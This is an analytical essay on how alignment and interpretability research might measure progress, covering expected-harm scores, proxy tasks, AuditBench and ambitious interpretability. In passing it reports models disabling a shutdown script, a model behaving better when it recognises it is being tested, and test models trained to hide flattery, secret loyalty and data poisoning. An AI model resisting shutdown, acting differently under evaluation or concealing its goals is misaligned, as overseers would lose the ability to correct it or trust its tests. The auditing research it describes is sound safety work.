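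Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, describes the problems of a field without an agreed measure of progress. New researchers don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which approaches deserve more investment, and a few senior people, who may be wrong, end up setting the direction. He contrasts this with pretraining research, which has perplexity, a measure calculated directly from average loss. Researchers trust perplexity so much that they can safely make lowering it their goal. They could game it, but in his experience that is not a serious problem.

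Perplexity works well there because the aim is to predict all kinds of text. That doesn't make it a good guide to safety, for which Marks proposes a different measure.

### What a single number leaves out

Like any behaviour score, an expected-harm score covers only the behaviours someone has listed. Adding a term for "unknown behaviours" wouldn't help much, because nobody could say which mechanisms to attribute that harm to.

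A behaviour's severity rating can also change as researchers learn why a model does it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model solving maths problems learned that it would be shut down before finishing, and sometimes disabled the shutdown script even when told to allow the shutdown. Resisting shutdown is near the top of most lists of dangerous behaviour. But when the team read the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. Once the prompt stated that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, but researchers at Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted. A severity weight chosen before this investigation would have been much too high for Gemini, though perhaps not for every model.

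A number that people try to improve can also stop measuring what they care about, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Nanda, Engels and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically.

A score can be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. In Anthropic's alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical option in situations it identified as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted an internal direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction might have carried some misaligned content, though Nanda, Engels and colleagues doubt it. They also point out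 that the 8% is informative only because nobody was trying to raise it. If the researchers had searched for the direction that produced the most misbehaviour, they would have found one whether or not the model was misaligned.

An expected-harm calculation would have used the 0% as its change-in-behaviour term, so every mechanism behind the hidden misbehaviour would have scored zero, regardless of the severity assigned.

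### Profiles, partial rankings and minimum standards

Researchers can avoid choosing weights by reporting a profile of several scores for each mechanism. The profiles below cover the two mechanisms from the ranking example and two general ones, and all the numbers are invented.

| Mechanism | Rise in average loss (nats) | Change in help with ordinary harmful requests | Change in help with nerve agents |
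|---|---|---|---|
| Copying earlier text | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Placing commas | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemistry knowledge | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 0.000005 | 0.9 | 0 |

A partial ranking puts one mechanism above another only if it leads on every score. Here, copying ranks above comma placement, but the other five pairs have no order. That result is hard to dispute, but it doesn't help anyone choose between refusal and chemistry. Adding more scores makes pairs harder to rank. If the scores were unrelated, one of two mechanisms would lead on all three about a quarter of the time, and on all of ten scores about one time in 500.

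A less strict version uses a range of severity weights. If every weight that anyone seriously defends is above 180, the chemistry mechanism ranks first whatever the exact value. If the defended weights run from 40 to 400, the ranking is unsettled, and people know they have to settle whether the weight is above 180.

If a developer sets minimum standards for severe harms, it doesn't have to decide how many phishing emails are as harmful as one nerve agent. For example, it could require that a model give usable help with nerve agents to no more than one in 10,000 people who seek it, however they ask. Researchers would first study the mechanisms that affect this rate until the model met the standard, then order the rest of their work by average loss or expected harm.

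Choosing the limit is still a value judgement, but an easier one, because people who disagree about s may agree that a particular rate is too high. Checking whether a model meets the limit is difficult. If estimates of rare behaviour can be wrong by a factor of 50, a developer who wants to be fairly sure the true rate is below one in 10,000 should aim for an estimate of about one in 500,000.

Researchers already combine scores in a similar way. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems look for training methods that improved several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving general ability. This treats general ability as a minimum to maintain and the safety scores as targets to improve. Interpretability research could also have a profile. Barez, Haklay and colleagues propose judging it by whether it leads to decisions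 and interventions outside the field. They use two dimensions, concreteness and validation, so a precise but untested proposal would do well only on concreteness.

Even if researchers agreed on how to rank mechanisms by importance for safety, they could not choose research projects from that ranking alone. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks argues that standard machine learning deals better than interpretability with problems that people can readily detect from a model's behaviour. Anyone can see whether a model refuses, and developers can train it to refuse more often. So refusal could rank first for safety and still be a poor subject for interpretability research, while a hidden goal that is less likely to cause harm might be a good one.

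### Measuring progress on safety tasks

Nanda, Engels and colleagues at DeepMind replace the common scale with a separate test for each project. They ask researchers to choose a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and then a proxy task, which is measurable on current models and tracks progress towards that goal. If the North Star is to stop models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task could be to suppress this behaviour in one current model. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal.

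They came to this view through their work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 they tried to improve the trade-off between loss recovered and the number of active features. They succeeded but couldn't say what a smaller error meant, how small it needed to be or what an autoencoder with that error could do. They learned more from tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where a simple probe beat detectors built on autoencoder features. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 case, the best method used a direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. They now think even attempts to reverse-engineer a model completely should be judged by results on tasks rather than by reconstruction error.

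Marks makes a related argument in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (2025). He asks interpretability researchers to show that their insight solves a problem better than methods that don't use interpretability, because an insight that isn't real should fail when someone tries to use it. He gives the example of a technique that highlights the parts of an image a classifier seems to rely on. The highlighted images looked convincing, but a 2018 study found that they looked just as convincing for a network with random weights.

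Neither proposal says how to compare two tasks. A team that chooses to work on test recognition instead of nerve agents has judged severity in words rather than numbers. Using words makes it easier for people to change their minds, since they can revise a North Star more easily than a published weight. It also means that the approach can't rank mechanisms, and its proponents don't claim that it can.

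One commenter objected to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that nobody can predict the value of the most important discoveries. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The paper's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

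*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, makes a different objection. It distinguishes two scoreboards, one for understanding a model and one for improving a chosen measure, and notes that a method can do well on one and badly on the other. The post argues that if researchers try to use both, the second will take over, because an improved number is easier to show than a better understanding. Interpretability researchers would then be doing the extra work of studying a model's internals while competing with methods that skip that work. The post urges researchers to commit to one scoreboard.

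The post's example is a tool Anthropic published in May 2026 that translates a model's activations into readable text. Its developers warned that the text could describe things the activations don't contain. That is a good reason to doubt this tool, but it doesn't show that the two scoreboards can't coexist. Nanda, Engels and colleagues count making a correct prediction as a proxy task. For example, predicting that removing one direction will stop a model from refusing tests understanding with a measurable result. The worry about which kind of work survives is harder to dismiss because it concerns how researchers and funders behave, and there is little evidence either way.

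### Auditing as a measurable science

Marks prefers to measure the success rate of auditing agents, which are AI systems that investigate a model for hidden problems. He proposes that researchers build tools to raise this rate on a standard set of test models. The idea grew out of an exercise in which Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers investigate it without knowing the objective. People can do such an audit only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an agent can start afresh each time. Researchers can therefore repeat the audit with and without a new tool and compare the results.

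When Marks wrote, this was more a plan than a measure, because only one high-quality test model existed for open-ended audits. He estimated that making it had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work, and that a similar one would by then take 1.5 to 3 months. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) added 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and then trained not to confess it. The behaviours include flattering users, inserting bad data and being secretly loyal to a country. An agent could make up to ten guesses about each model, and Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times per model with each of 13 sets of tools.

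With ordinary conversation alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this above 50%. They used a second model to write many varied prompts and returned all the replies to the agent, without looking at the internals of the model being tested. This seems to support the view that interpretability will rank below other methods if a single number decides the ranking.

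However, success varied widely between behaviours, which the average does not show. Agents reliably found flattery just by talking to the model, because it appeared in nearly every reply, but they often missed secret loyalty, because ordinary prompts never triggered it. For models that subtly opposed AI regulation and were trained in one particular way, a tool that answers questions about a model's activations raised success from 0% to 88%. A researcher who chose tools by the overall average would not have picked the one that worked best on this behaviour.

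Each behaviour makes up a fourteenth of that average. A tool that went from finding no cases of data poisoning to finding all of them would raise the average by 7 points, as would the same improvement on excessive optimism. Equal weights are also a judgement about severity, and someone worried about sabotage would surely choose different ones. A behaviour's weight depends on how many test models the developers built with it, not on how common it is, so a rare behaviour at least counts for something once it is on the list.

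The ranking of tools also changed when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them without the agent. Some tools reliably turned up evidence of the hidden behaviour but didn't help the agent, which used them too little, followed false leads or failed to recognise the evidence. The score of a tool tested alone can therefore be as misleading as a single average.

In the comments on Marks's proposal, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that bad measures are worse than none, because they mislead people, and that great science comes from new concepts that old measures can't assess. Marks agreed that bad measures are worse than none but said Ngo hadn't shown that this one was bad. Fabien Roger, also commenting, expected most techniques to succeed on nearly all attempts against one test model and on almost none against another. If so, he thought, progress would come from finding a technique for each kind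 of problem, and a rise in the average success rate from 50% to 60% would not be very informative.

Greenblatt worried that the test models would differ too much from the dangerous ones. Simply questioning current systems works well because they are bad at keeping secrets, but he doesn't expect it to work on the systems that concern him most. Marks shares some of this concern and wants tests built on problems that nobody planted, such as the flattery in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. The researchers would still have to know about each problem to mark the auditors' answers.

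### Trying to understand everything

If researchers could explain a whole model, they wouldn't need to decide in advance which mechanisms mattered. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defends this aim. He compares it to replacing print statements with a debugger, which reveals mistaken assumptions that programmers didn't know they had made. He also expects future systems to differ from current ones, and thinks a safety method is more likely to keep working on them if people understand why it works.

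Gao disagrees that ambitious work lacks good measures. He suggests testing explanations of features by replacing a model's activations with ones simulated from the explanations, and using causal scrubbing to test whether a circuit is sufficient. In both tests, the model's performance should not fall. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions, so researchers use weaker ones and can make progress by passing steadily harder tests. He reports that his team can now explain some simple behaviours with about half a dozen components, whereas a well-known 2022 circuit for a similarly simple behaviour needed more than two dozen whole attention heads. His team did this in new models it had trained to be easier to interpret, not in existing ones.

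These tests avoid severity weights only when the explanation is complete. Until then, "performance should not fall" has to mean performance on some text, and if that is ordinary text, how often a behaviour appears determines how much it counts. One commenter doubted that a complete explanation was possible, because answering any question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidated the answer.

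The choice between the strategies also resembles an expected-harm calculation. 80,000 Hours summarises Nanda's change of mind as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". For example, a 2% chance of a benefit worth 100 has the same expected value as a 50% chance of a benefit worth 4, but nobody has measured the actual probabilities or benefits. This uncertainty is a reason for the field to pursue both strategies, which both sides say they want.

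Researchers differ more sharply over what they can safely ignore. Nanda, Engels and colleagues think that a network has some clear structure, which explains the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. They are willing to leave the tail unexplained or to limit the damage it could do. The safety of this approach depends on whether the dangerous mechanisms belong to the clear structure or the tail, and we can't infer that from how rarely a mechanism acts. Refusal has little effect on average loss, yet a single direction in the activations controls much of this behaviour in many chat models. Scattered facts about nerve agents may be just as rare in text but much harder to locate in the network.
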